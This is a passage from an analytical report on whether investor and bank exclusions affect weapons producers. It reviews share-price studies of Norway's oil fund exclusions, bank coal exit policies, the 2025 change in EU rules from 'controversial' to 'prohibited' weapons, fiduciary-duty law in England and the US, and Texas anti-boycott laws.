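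The real figure is probably near the top of the table. The oil fund has roughly 70 percent of its $2.3 trillion in listed shares, and that holding is about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so all listed shares must be worth a little over $100 trillion. Campaigners count more than $4 trillion managed by institutions that avoid nuclear weapon producers. Even if those institutions owned only shares, they would hold about 4 percent of the total.

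An effect this small could still matter to a company with a very small weapons line. If investors holding 10 percent of all invested money excluded a company worth $10 billion, the company would gain about $4 million in market value by giving up the weapon. At 80 percent, it would gain about $150 million. No board would give up a profitable missile programme for $4 million. But Hanwha sold its cluster munitions business at a price that valued the whole business at only about $9 million, so a parent company might find it worthwhile to give up a business that small to remove even a slight discount on its shares.

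### Index funds do not buy what others sell

The formula assumes that every investor who does not exclude a company is ready to buy more of its shares. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, object that index funds do not buy the shares that excluders sell, so active investors have to buy all of them. The fraction of money held by active investors then replaces 1 − γ in the formula. If 10 percent of money excludes weapons producers and index funds hold nine-tenths of the rest, active investors hold only 9 percent of the total, and the effect in the weapons example rises tenfold, from 0.3 to about 3 basis points.

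Cheng and colleagues modelled investors who gradually drop the most polluting tenth of companies. When few investors exclude and many invest actively, the excluded companies' cost of capital rises by 1 to 2 basis points. When investors holding 15 percent of the money exclude and nine-tenths of the remaining money is invested passively, it rises by 18 to 24 basis points and share prices fall by 2.8 to 6.3 percent. The effect is larger if one event, such as a new climate policy, could hurt all the excluded companies at once, because active investors then take on a risk they cannot spread. Weapons producers may share such a risk, since a cut in defence budgets would hurt most of them.

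This is a good objection to the very small estimates, but even 24 basis points is modest. Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against companies that entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the largest social index fund tracks, and found that share prices hardly reacted. Cheng and colleagues cite Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, who found that the campaign against apartheid had only weak effects on the share prices of companies doing business in South Africa.

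### The oil fund's announcements

The oil fund's exclusions come close to a natural experiment. The fund is a large shareholder, and it usually sells its shares before it announces an exclusion and publishes its reasons, so researchers can study the effects of the sale and the news separately.

In *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value*, Atta-Darkua (2017) studied 116 exclusions up to 2016. She used share prices from about two years before each announcement to estimate how the company's shares normally moved with the market. She then attributed the difference between the actual and predicted returns in the days around the announcement to the exclusion. From two days before the announcement to the day itself, the average company lost 1.1 percent, or $65 million in market value. The loss had reached $185 million by the fifth day after the announcement, but the shares recovered within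 two working weeks.

The initial drop is less certain than these figures suggest. Of the 116 companies, 44 were coal companies excluded in April 2016, so anything else that moved coal shares that month could distort the average. When Atta-Darkua combined companies excluded at the same time into one portfolio, only the drop up to the announcement day remained statistically significant.

Investors seem to have reacted more to the criticism of the company than to the loss of a shareholder. The drop was no smaller for the 23 companies in which the fund had owned no shares, and it was similar for ten companies that the fund kept although the Council on Ethics had recommended excluding them. Share prices had also dipped about 20 trading days before the announcement, probably when the fund was selling, but they recovered in about ten days.

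Ownership data show that over the following year, pension funds and endowments reduced their stakes in excluded companies by about 21 percent, while total institutional ownership fell by only about 1 percent. Index funds increased their holdings by more than the average fund did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues, because an index fund that receives new savings buys more of every company, whether or not anyone else is selling. The pattern fits the theory that investors who object to a company sell their shares to investors who do not.

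Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025), in *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions*, repeated the analysis with exclusions up to 2021. They also found a drop at the announcement, but no significant loss a week later. They then measured from two months before the announcement, to include the fund's sales. On average, the shares had risen slightly by the time of the announcement, when they should have been lower if selling 1.5 percent of a company had permanently reduced its price.

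### High returns without a causal effect

Berle and colleagues also measured long-run returns, using an imaginary portfolio that bought each company in the month after the fund excluded it and sold it if the fund readmitted it. From 2005 to 2021 this portfolio earned about 5 percent a year more than its exposure to standard market risks would explain, an excess that finance researchers call alpha. When larger companies had more weight, alpha was almost 7 percent.

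The figure probably overstates the returns on weapons producers. Companies excluded for their conduct had an alpha of 8.5 percent. Those excluded for their products had an alpha of 3.4 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the 122 product exclusions, 75 were for coal and 26 for weapons, and Berle and colleagues give no separate result for weapons.

An earlier study by Hoepner and Schopohl, which Berle and colleagues discuss, compared the companies excluded by the oil fund and by Sweden's public pension funds with the funds' benchmarks and found no significant difference in returns. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Share prices fluctuate so much that researchers need many years of data to detect even a large difference in average returns, and Hoepner and Schopohl had a shorter period. Even the longer study's data are compatible with a true alpha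 anywhere between about 1 and 9 percent.

The theory predicts high returns on excluded shares if exclusion makes capital scarce, because a lower price means a higher return for buyers. But the fund cannot have caused an effect this large at the time of the announcement. If it had raised the return that investors require from 8 to 13 percent, the $62.50 share would have fallen to about $38.50. A lasting loss of 38 percent would be obvious, and the studies found only a temporary drop of 1 or 2 percent.

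Berle and colleagues favour a more plausible explanation, that many investors were already avoiding the companies on the fund's list. The Council works mainly from public information, so other investors could already find out that a company mined coal, for example. If so, the companies' share prices would have fallen years earlier, and the fund's own sale would have had almost no further effect. Consistent with this, the same companies had a similar alpha in the two years before the fund excluded them, although that estimate is not statistically significant.

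The high returns may have causes other than scarce capital. Investors may have wanted compensation for risks that the standard measures miss, such as lawsuits or new regulation. The companies may also have made more money than investors expected, in which case the high returns would reflect past luck rather than the return the companies must offer to raise money now.

The same caution applies to companies that the fund readmitted. Their alpha was 5.6 percent a year while they were on the exclusion list and about zero afterwards. Berle and colleagues suggest that a company can lower its cost of capital by some 5 percentage points by reforming. That seems far too optimistic, because such a large fall in the cost of capital should make the share price jump. Atta-Darkua found no rise when the fund announced readmissions, though she had only nine cases. Investors may have noticed the reforms earlier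 and bid the price up gradually. Part of the 5.6 percent would then be a one-time rise that was over by the time the companies were readmitted, which would explain why the alpha disappeared.

### Whether excluded companies changed

The fund excluded 189 companies between 2005 and 2021 and readmitted only 26 of them, or 14 percent, by Berle and colleagues' count. Almost all of the 26 had ended the activity or sold the business responsible. One did not have to change its conduct, because the fund had excluded it for supplying Myanmar's military and the relevant UN sanctions ended.

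Excluded weapons producers were readmitted much more often than other companies. Berle and colleagues' table of reasons for readmission names 32 companies, apparently including some from after 2021. Eleven of them made weapons, although weapons account for only 26 of the 189 exclusions. General Dynamics, Hanwha, L-3, Raytheon and Thales were readmitted after ending their work on cluster munitions, and five others after ending their work on nuclear weapons. A large arms or engineering group can drop one product far more easily than a coal company can give up coal. It can also resume the work, as BAE's second exclusion shows.

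These readmissions include every company that changed, whatever its reasons. Companies stopped making cluster munitions when orders had dried up, and the fund would have readmitted them too. The fund readmitted Walmart after it settled lawsuits over labour conditions and checked its suppliers for child labour, but Walmart may have been more worried about its customers than about Norway. To attribute the changes to exclusion, researchers would need to show that excluded companies changed more often than similar companies that the fund kept, and Berle and colleagues do not make that comparison.

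They looked for signs that companies reformed to raise money more cheaply. Companies with fast-growing revenue, which are more likely to need capital, were somewhat more likely to get off the list, but the evidence is weak. Of the companies still on the list at the end of the period, 37 percent had issued new shares while excluded, so exclusion had evidently not shut them out of the stock market.

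Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin reach a more favourable conclusion in *Are exclusions by large public investors effective in changing the behavior*. They followed 156 excluded companies and found that carbon emissions fell relative to assets after exclusion, while ESG scores and spending on investment and research rose. In their conference draft, they attribute the improvement to the fund. However, their main analysis compares excluded companies with themselves at other times, not with similar companies that the fund kept. The fund tends to exclude a company when its record is at its worst, so some improvement is likely anyway. Many of the companies were also in the coal business, which was under pressure from governments and banks in the same years. Falling emissions are also not evidence of whether an arms company has stopped making a weapon.

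### Banks that stopped lending to coal

The best evidence that withholding finance can change an industry comes from coal. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks around the world that had promised to limit or end their business with coal mines and coal-fired power plants. These banks had previously provided about 60 percent of the industry's debt financing.

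Green and Vallee compared different banks' lending to the same coal company in the same year. Banks with strict policies lent significantly less than banks with weak policies or none. Coal companies might have wanted to borrow less, but that cannot explain a difference between banks lending to the same company.

Green and Vallee then tested whether companies could replace the lost money. Because companies tend to stay with the same banks for years, the researchers measured each company's exposure by combining its banking relationships from before the policies with the date and strictness of each bank's later policy. One company might have raised 60 percent of its debt through a bank that later left coal, and another only 10 percent. The bank's decision affects the first company much more, for reasons that have little to do with how well either company is doing at the time. If other lenders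 could easily replace the bank, both companies should go on borrowing as before.

Green and Vallee found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to banks' coal exit policies (roughly, the gap between a typical company and a fairly exposed one) cut a company's annual debt issuance by 20 percent. Small companies, mining companies and those with little business outside coal were affected most. There was little sign that companies made up the difference by borrowing from other banks or selling shares. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal said in 2020 that his company had strong support from its banks, but in 2023 he said that coal producers were finding it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding.

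The policies also seem to have affected power generation. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, owners more exposed to the policies were more likely to close coal-fired plants, and the plants they kept open emitted less. Green and Vallee estimate that the policies prevented about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions between 2015 and 2021, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and global coal production was still growing. The results would be misleading if companies already in decline happened to use the banks that later adopted strict policies, but Green and Vallee found no such trend before the policies.

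Losing a loan probably hurts a company more than having a fund sell its shares, because the company has to find new money. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy the shares, but a new lender first has to learn about the company and may wonder why its old bank left. Banks that finance power plants also often lend only in certain regions, which limits the choice of new lenders. If the loan falls due before the company finds a replacement, the company has to repay it out of its own cash.

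Other lending studies that Green and Vallee review are less encouraging for campaigners. In a programme called Operation Choke Point, American officials pressed some banks to drop certain kinds of customers. Only a small group of banks withdrew, and the customers they dropped found other lenders and borrowed as much as before. Another study looked at banks that had promised not to finance mountaintop removal, a way of mining coal by blasting off the tops of mountains. The banks did not appear to keep their promise, and the mining companies were unaffected.

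### From coal to arms

Green and Vallee expect similar results in other industries that need a lot of capital and raise it through banks. Arms companies fit this description poorly because governments carry much of the cost and risk of weapons programmes. A coal-fired plant, by contrast, costs a great deal to build and takes decades to pay for itself.

The share of lenders that withdraw matters just as much. Most of the banks that financed coal adopted exit policies, but the banks that lend most to nuclear weapon producers have no plans to stop. If only a few European banks refuse to lend, other banks will probably take over the loans, as they did under Operation Choke Point. A broader refusal would mainly threaten heavily indebted contractors such as Amentum and Peraton.

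The failed promises on mountaintop removal may be the closest parallel to a bank's policy on one type of weapon. Mountaintop removal is one of several methods a mining company can use, just as a nuclear bomb's tail kit is one of Boeing's many products. A bank would have to stop lending for Boeing's airliners too in order to stop financing the tail kit.

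## Weapons exclusions in EU finance rules and stock indices

An index or a finance rule can exclude a company from thousands of funds without anyone at those funds deciding to exclude it. Two sets of European Union finance rules address weapons. One requires investment funds to report their holdings in certain weapons companies, and the other bars such companies from share and bond indices that carry an official climate label. Both cover cluster munitions, but neither now covers nuclear weapons.

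### From a data entry to a sale

A data provider first records that a company is involved with a weapon. The firm that compiles an index checks this record against its published rules, usually at a scheduled review, and drops any company that doesn't meet them. Funds that track the index then sell the shares, because they have promised savers the return on the index. For example, if funds with €20 billion track an index in which a company makes up 0.5 percent, they sell €100 million of its shares when the company leaves the index.

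If the index compiler later narrows its exclusion rules, the company returns to the index and the same funds have to buy its shares. A company that wants to return therefore has to convince a data provider or an index compiler instead of hundreds of fund managers. A mistake in the data, such as MSCI's apparently incomplete description of Boeing's nuclear work, also affects every fund that relies on that data.

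Some data comes from the organisations being assessed. GRESB, which collects sustainability data on property and infrastructure, asks respondents whether they made or sold controversial weapons. According to GRESB's *Indicator 14*, they select yes or no and do not have to supply evidence. That is probably good enough for an office landlord, but it would be a poor check on an engineering group.

### The duty to report exposure

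The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation of 2019 governs what fund managers and other financial firms in the EU must tell investors about sustainability. Its detailed rules include a numbered list of harms that a fund can report on. Indicator 14 is the share of a fund's investments in companies "involved in the manufacture or selling of controversial weapons". The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025) says that the indicator covers only anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and that the definition "does not cover nuclear weapons".

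A €1 billion fund with €5 million in a cluster munition manufacturer would therefore report 0.5 percent. Its shares in Airbus would add nothing to the figure, because Airbus's joint ventures make nuclear missiles but no weapon on the list.

The fund may keep the manufacturer's shares as long as it reports them. But a fund whose objective is sustainable investment must explain how its holdings avoid significant harm, taking indicator 14 into account. Financial advisers must also consider such harms when a client asks for sustainable products. Selling a small holding would be easier than explaining to these clients why the figure for indicator 14 is above zero.

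Funds took up the indicator quickly. In July 2022, FE fundinfo, a fund data company, analysed more than 78,000 standard reporting forms from nearly 200 fund groups. Over 96 percent of funds with sustainable investment as their objective considered their exposure to controversial weapons, as did almost 88 percent of the much larger group of funds that promote environmental or social characteristics. These percentages are an upper limit on how many funds excluded the manufacturers because of the indicator, since a fund can consider its exposure and still keep the shares.

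### The climate benchmarks

The EU's two climate labels for indices are the Paris-aligned Benchmark and the less demanding Climate Transition Benchmark. Both labels are voluntary, but an index compiler that uses either must follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2020). Article 12 excludes companies "involved in any activities related to controversial weapons" from Paris-aligned indices and, since the end of 2022, from Climate Transition indices as well.

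The weapons rule has no minimum share of revenue, so a Paris-aligned index must exclude a company that earns even 0.01 percent of its revenue from cluster munitions, although it can include one that earns 9 percent from oil.

The 2020 text defined controversial weapons as those referred to in international treaties, UN principles and, where applicable, national laws, but did not name any. The Commission later pointed out that the treaties EU countries have joined do not use the word "controversial". One index compiler could defend excluding Airbus because a UN treaty bans nuclear weapons, while another could defend including it because France has not joined that treaty.

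On 28 August 2025 the European Commission adopted a regulation *amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818 as regards the definition of prohibited weapons*. It replaced "controversial weapons" with "prohibited weapons" and limited the exclusion to the four kinds of weapon that indicator 14 covers. A weapon counts as prohibited only if a treaty that most EU countries have joined bans its use, possession, development, transfer, manufacture and stockpiling. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists the four treaties and adopts their definitions.

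Europalov's *Finansielle referanseverdier* (2025) lists the change as Regulation 2025/1775, published on 30 December 2025. It entered into force on 19 January 2026, and MLex's *‘Controversial weapons’ clarified as ‘prohibited’ in EU green benchmarks* (2025) reports that existing indices had until 30 June to adapt. The Commission allowed this time because it expected index funds to trade in response and wanted to avoid disturbing the market.

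The table compares these rules with the nuclear rule in MSCI's Screened Indexes, which MSCI applies by choice.

| Rule | Weapons covered | Companies covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator 14 | Mines, cluster munitions, chemical and biological weapons | Those that make or sell them | Fund reports its exposure |
| Climate benchmarks, 2020 text | None named; nuclear weapons open to interpretation | Those involved in any related activity | Index leaves them out |
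| Climate benchmarks since January 2026 | The same four as indicator 14 | Those involved in any related activity | Index leaves them out |
| MSCI's nuclear rule since February 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Makers of warheads, whole nuclear missiles or parts exclusively for them | Index leaves them out |

The EU rule covers fewer types of weapons than MSCI's index exclusions but is stricter about companies' involvement in them. "Any related activity" could include making ordinary parts or maintaining old stockpiles. But the regulation does not define "involved", so data providers have to decide how to treat subsidiaries, joint ventures and minor components.

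Airbus would probably fail MSCI's nuclear rule but pass the EU's weapons rule. An Indian company that builds nuclear-armed submarines would also pass the EU rule, but the MSCI index family that judges companies by their home country would presumably exclude it. The EU rule is therefore the most permissive of the three on nuclear weapons.

### The Commission's reasons for leaving out nuclear weapons

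Three EU governments commented on the definition while the Commission was drafting it, and some of their suggestions would have widened it. The Commission refused to widen it because some of the relevant treaties ban only the use of a weapon and not its production. It also argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals. It wanted a definition with a firm legal basis, so it left out weapons that no treaty bans.

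These reasons do not exclude the nuclear ban treaty, which forbids production and possession as well as use. It is off the list only because a listed treaty must have most EU countries as members. According to the Commission's notice, Austria, Ireland and Malta are the three EU countries that have signed it. The cluster munition treaty meets the requirement, since the notice lists 19 of the 27 EU countries as members (Austria appears twice).

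Counting how many governments have joined a treaty is a reasonable way to write a rule for the whole EU. It would be odd for the Commission to treat France's nuclear deterrent as prohibited when France and most of its neighbours reject the nuclear ban. But the count is a poor guide to how much harm a weapon does, and a saver who buys a climate fund may care more about the harm.

Three political groups in the European Parliament objected to the change. The Left group's objection, *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* (Schirdewan, Botenga and colleagues, 2025), lists the weapons that the new definition leaves out: nuclear weapons, depleted uranium, incendiary weapons, weapons that wound with undetectable fragments, blinding lasers and lethal autonomous weapons. It argues that people who buy a climate fund may reasonably expect it to avoid the makers of such weapons.

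They also pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids 26 of the 27 EU countries from making nuclear weapons. But the treaty permits the 27th, France, to keep its own, so the argument is weak against the companies that build French missiles. It would be stronger against manufacturers in India or Israel.

Their point about future weapons is stronger. Under the old wording, an index compiler could have excluded producers of autonomous weapons in response to a new UN principle or national law against them. Now the exclusion has to wait until governments negotiate a treaty, most EU countries join it and the Commission amends its list. Even the cluster munition treaty, which was unusually quick, took more than three years from the first conference to its entry into force.

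Regulations of this kind take effect unless Parliament or the EU governments veto them, and a veto in Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent. The European Parliament's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025) records that all three motions failed on 26 November 2025. Some opponents of the regulation accepted the case for rearmament. The Social Democrats wrote in their motion that the geopolitical situation "merits substantial investments in defence", and the European Parliament's voting list for that day shows that the Left requested a separate vote on those words.

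### What the narrower definition kept and lost

The new definition still excludes makers of the weapons that treaties ban most clearly, and it is harder to evade because index compilers can no longer claim to be unsure whether cluster munitions count. The rule may constrain companies more than some of their governments do. The Commission notes that Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have announced plans to leave the mine ban treaty. Every index with an EU climate label would still have to exclude a company that made anti-personnel mines for the Finnish army.

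However, the rule now has the same gaps as the treaties, including the exemption for certain anti-armour shells. The new definition also drops the reference to national laws, such as Belgium's ban on financing companies that make depleted uranium munitions. The Commission says its definition is a minimum and that financial firms must still obey the law of each country where they operate. But the Belgian act exempts funds committed to following an index. If a climate index included such a company, a Belgian fund that tracked the index could apparently buy the shares without breaking either rule.

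The nuclear exclusion was the largest loss, though its practical effect depends on the index compilers. The old text never clearly required the exclusion, and the new one still lets compilers exclude nuclear weapon producers if they disclose the criterion. But compilers have lost a legal reason to do so. One that keeps the exclusion now has to defend it to customers as its own choice, while European governments want more money to go to arms companies. MSCI narrowed its nuclear rule in February 2026, a few weeks after the EU change took effect. The timing alone does not prove that MSCI was following the Commission, because it had already proposed a narrower rule in November 2025 and the Screened Indexes are not EU climate benchmarks.

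### Making room for defence

The new definition was part of a broader effort to direct money to arms companies. In March 2025 the Commission published a defence plan and projected that investment under it could reach about €800 billion over four years. That December, Parliament voted 519 to 119 to change several EU funding programmes to support defence, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus’ of legislative amendments* (2025). Those changes concern public money and do not affect what private investors may exclude.

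The Commission's notice on sustainable finance does address private investors, though it is guidance and creates no new law. In it, the Commission asks them to assess arms companies case by case and to limit their exclusions to the four weapons. It also states that excluding the defence industry as such "would not be consistent" with the legal framework. This overstates the rules cited in the notice, which require funds to disclose certain harms. A manager who avoids all arms companies and says so does not break those rules.

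In the notice, the Commission also opposes excluding companies because they earn more than a set share of revenue from arms. It is concerned that such tests penalise small companies, which often make nothing but arms. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also dislike revenue tests, but they want investors to exclude more companies, not fewer as the Commission does.

Funds also report on companies' breaches of international standards for responsible business, including human rights standards. In the same notice, the Commission encourages funds to count compliance with export controls in a company's favour. But a government's decision to license a sale is poor evidence of how the buyer will use the weapon, as with Textron's cluster bombs in Yemen.

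### The revision of the disclosure rules

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to rewrite the disclosure regulation itself. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the detailed rules that contain indicator 14. Funds that make sustainability claims would have to fit one of three categories, called Sustainable, Transition and ESG Basics. According to Mondaq's *SFDR 2.0 In Focus*, at least 70 percent of a fund's investments would have to follow the strategy it advertises, and each category would have minimum exclusions.

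For cluster munitions, the proposal could be a bigger change than the new benchmark definition. Indicator 14 lets a fund hold a manufacturer and report the holding. The proposal would bar funds in the Transition category from holding any company with activities related to controversial weapons, according to a summary in the National Law Review. If the final law uses the same four weapons as the climate benchmarks, these funds will have to avoid cluster munition manufacturers but may hold nuclear weapon producers.

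Before they began negotiating, the EU governments and Parliament disagreed about exclusions, among other things. They reached a political agreement on 19 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026). Investment Week's *‘Clear categorisation system’ hailed as EU agrees on provisional SFDR changes* (2026) describes the agreement as provisional, so both sides still have to adopt it formally. Both had asked for funds to have two years to comply after the law enters into force. If they kept that period, the new categories will not apply before about 2029.

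### Investors that moved first

Danske Bank, Allianz and PFA had all loosened their exclusions of nuclear weapons producers by May 2025. The Commission did not adopt the narrower benchmark definition until August 2025, so that change cannot have caused these decisions. Indicator 14 had never covered nuclear weapons. The investors had excluded the producers voluntarily and could reverse those exclusions without any change in EU rules.

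The campaigners who recorded these changes did not report any of the investors returning to cluster munition manufacturers. Most European governments have joined a treaty banning cluster munitions, and national laws and the EU's own list also support excluding their manufacturers. An investor that avoids nuclear weapons, by contrast, usually goes further than its government.

Other investors have kept their nuclear weapons exclusions. Norway's oil fund is one of the largest of these investors, though it may readmit most of the excluded producers after the current review.

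The Commission says arms companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, have trouble raising money because of investors' policies. Dropping a ban on all arms companies, or on those that earn more than a small share of their revenue from arms, could help a small manufacturer of drones or armour. But dropping an exclusion for nuclear weapons mostly benefits companies like Airbus, Boeing and BAE, which already have plenty of investors.

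## Fiduciary duty and American laws against ethical exclusion

Fiduciary duty, the legal duty of trustees and managers to act for those whose money they hold, limits the reasons for which pension trustees may exclude a weapons producer. English law leaves trustees a fair amount of room for ethical exclusion, while American federal law leaves company pension plans much less. Some American states also penalise banks and fund managers that refuse to deal with certain industries.

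### How English law came to allow ethical exclusion

*Cowan v Scargill* (1985) concerned the coal industry's pension fund. The trustees appointed by the miners' union, led by its president Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped adding to its foreign investments and avoided energy industries that competed with coal. The judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He held that trustees must serve the best interests of present and future pensioners, which for a pension fund normally means their financial interests. Many of these pensioners had left mining or were miners' widows, and would gain little from support for the coal industry.

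Megarry did allow a narrow exception. If all the beneficiaries were adults who strictly condemned armaments, for example, they might benefit from earning less and not investing in arms companies. But no large pension fund has members who all agree on this, and many trustees concluded that they had to ignore ethics altogether.

The government later asked the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, to clear up the confusion. The Law Commission's *Background Material on the Law of Pension Investment* (2016) reprints its 2014 guidance, which separates financial from non-financial reasons. Trustees who sell tobacco shares because lawsuits might ruin the companies have a financial reason, and they may always act on one. If they sell because it is wrong to profit from a product that kills people, their reason is non-financial, and they must meet two tests:

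- they have good reason to think that the members share their concern;
- the decision does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund.

The first test does not require unanimity, and a majority against the investment may be enough if the other members are neutral. If a sizeable minority strongly disagrees, the Commission expects the courts to want trustees to consider only financial factors. On the second test, the Commission cites *Harries v Church Commissioners*, a 1992 case about the Church of England's investments. The Church Commissioners had decided that they could exclude 13 percent of the market but not 37 percent, and the court would not interfere.

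IFoA and ICSWG, which represent actuaries and investment consultants, reported confusion among trustees and doubted that the two-stage test was workable. The government at first rejected the Commission's advice to clarify the law, according to Professional Pensions' *Government rejects Law Commission's advice on fiduciary duty*.

In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), two charities wanted to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, even if this reduced their returns. The High Court held that trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes (Somers-Joce and Koch, *Butler-Sloss v The Charity Commission*, 2022). They have to weigh how badly an investment conflicts with those purposes against the risk of losing money. Trustees who do this properly and reach a reasonable policy have done their duty, even if a court would have decided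 differently (judgment quoted in the UK government's *Government response*). *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a scholarly note on the case, concludes that charity trustees have broader discretion than lawyers had thought.

Pension trustees can't fully rely on this reasoning. Owning shares in an oil company may work against an environmental charity's purpose of protecting the environment, but owning shares in a cluster munition manufacturer does not work against a pension fund's purpose, which is to pay pensions.

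British ministers have also tried to stop public pension funds from divesting. In 2016 they issued guidance that local government funds should not pursue boycotts of foreign countries or British defence companies. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the minister had exceeded his powers, because he could regulate how the funds approached ethical questions but not which investments they avoided. Parliament gave ministers wider powers over these funds in 2022.

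### Excluding 0.1 percent of an index, and 5 percent

Suppose a British pension fund has £1 billion in an index fund, and a cluster munition producer makes up 0.1 percent of the index. The trustees may not need a survey to meet the first test. The Law Commission uses cluster bombs as an example of when trustees can make assumptions about members' views, because Britain has ratified the treaty banning them. If some members also wrote in to agree and none wrote to disagree, the trustees would have enough evidence.

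The second test is also easy to pass. If the producer's shares return 20 percentage points more than the rest of the index in a year, the fund misses out on £200,000, or 0.02 percent of its value. Changing funds may cost more. The trustees would have to move to an index fund that excludes the producer, and an extra fee of 0.05 percent would cost £500,000 a year. They should therefore compare fees before considering the producer's prospects.

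Now suppose the excluded company makes up 5 percent of the index. The same 20-point difference costs the fund £10 million, or 1 percent of its value. In a year when the company does badly, the fund gains by not owning it, so an adviser might truthfully say that the exclusion has no expected cost. But the test is about the *risk* of significant detriment, and it's unclear how much a risk counts if it could equally turn out well. The 13 percent in the Church case is only partly reassuring for a single-company exclusion, because it covered a group of companies whose good and bad years partly cancel out.

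The trustees could probably still exclude such a company if it made cluster munitions, provided they took professional advice and had strong evidence of their members' views. The Law Commission allows some possible detriment when members feel very strongly. But no weapons producer comes near 5 percent of a broad world index. Only the largest technology companies do, and no treaty bans their products. Members would probably disagree about them, so the exclusion would struggle to pass the first test, whatever its cost.

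Trustees can get around the limit on financial detriment if the trust deed expressly permits the exclusion or if members choose an ethical fund for themselves. The second option reaches few people, because most members of British workplace schemes stay in the default fund.

### American pension law and the airline case

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most pension plans run by private American employers. The people who run these plans must act solely in the members' interest, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable costs. They must also invest prudently and diversify. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits. Trustees therefore can't justify excluding a maker of cluster bombs by showing that every member abhors the weapons.

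Under a 2022 Labor Department rule, if two investments serve the members' financial interests equally well, trustees may choose between them on other grounds. Trustees could use this rule to pick an index fund that leaves out a producer making up 0.1 percent of the index, if the fund charged the same fees as the ordinary one. If the producer made up 5 percent, it would be much harder to argue that the two funds were financially equal. The department said in 2025 that it would replace the rule.

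*Spence v American Airlines* made employers more nervous. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline in 2023 on behalf of other members of its retirement plans. He objected that BlackRock, which managed index funds for the plans, used its shareholder votes to press companies on climate and other causes, so the case was about voting rather than excluding companies.

In January 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor, of a federal court in Texas, ruled that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty but not its duty of prudence. It had monitored its fund managers much as other large employers did, but it had let its own corporate interests influence how it supervised the plans. Those interests included its ties to BlackRock, a large shareholder that also held some of the airline's debt. That September O'Connor awarded no damages, because the members had not shown that they had lost money, but he ordered the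 airline to ensure that voting and other shareholder activity on the plans' behalf served only financial ends.

A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and much of this one depended on the airline's particular relationship with BlackRock. Still, it shows that an employer can lose such a case even if its workers lost no money. An American trustee who excluded a producer on moral grounds would take a legal risk even at a weight of 0.1 percent. Selling because the company might lose its export licences would be much safer, since that is a financial reason.

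### The Texas firearms law

ERISA does not cover the pension funds of state and local governments, so states can set their own rules for those funds. States also decide which firms they hire. Since 2021, some states have used both powers against financial firms that avoid particular industries. Texas passed two laws of this kind in 2021, one on firearms and one on fossil fuels.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 19* bars public bodies from buying goods or services from a company unless the company confirms in writing that it does not discriminate against the firearms industry. The requirement took effect on 1 September 2021 and applies to contracts worth at least $100,000 with companies that have ten or more full-time employees. The law affects banks because cities, school districts and the state hire them to underwrite bonds.

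The act draws no line between civilian and military weapons. It defines a firearm as a weapon that "expels a projectile by the action of explosive or expanding gases". Read literally, that covers an army rifle, a tank gun and a howitzer. Ammunition includes propellant powder, so the act would also cover a company that makes artillery charges. Bombs are dropped and missiles fly on their own engines, so a company that makes only those is probably outside the act. According to an analysis by the Texas Legislature, the act was meant to deny state contracts to companies that try to restrict gun or ammunition sales, which suggests that legislators were thinking about gun shops.

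A bank that excludes cluster munition producers could probably still sign the confirmation. The act forbids refusing business to a company "based solely on its status" as a firearm entity. If the bank lends to other rifle makers but turns away one that also makes cluster shells, its objection is to the shells. A bank that refuses the whole arms industry runs a greater legal risk. The act concerns trade with the gun company itself, such as lending and underwriting. Buying existing shares is not trade with the company, so a fund that declines to own a gunmaker has a good defence.

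European banks have a further problem because the act's exception for refusals that comply with "federal, state, or local law" does not mention foreign law. The act also counts a company's parent and affiliates as part of the company, so a Dutch bank whose American subsidiary wants to underwrite Texas bonds could not rely on this exception for an exclusion that Dutch law requires. It would have to argue that it excluded the customer because of the particular weapon or something else about that customer.

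Citigroup's case shows how much pressure the law can put on a bank. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, the bank required retailers it did business with to restrict gun sales, for example by not selling to people under 21. In January 2023 the Texas attorney general's office decided this policy was discriminatory and stopped approving most public bond deals that Citigroup underwrote. The bank dropped the policy in June 2025. Other states and the federal government had also been pressing banks by then, so Texas was not solely responsible for the change.

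### The fossil fuel law in court

The other Texas law, SB 13, penalises financial firms that "boycott energy companies". Like the firearms law, it bars public contracts with the firms, but it also requires state funds to sell their investments in them. The state comptroller decides which firms and funds to list. *Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the list included more than a dozen financial companies and about 332 investment funds, and that state pension funds had sold billions of dollars of holdings.

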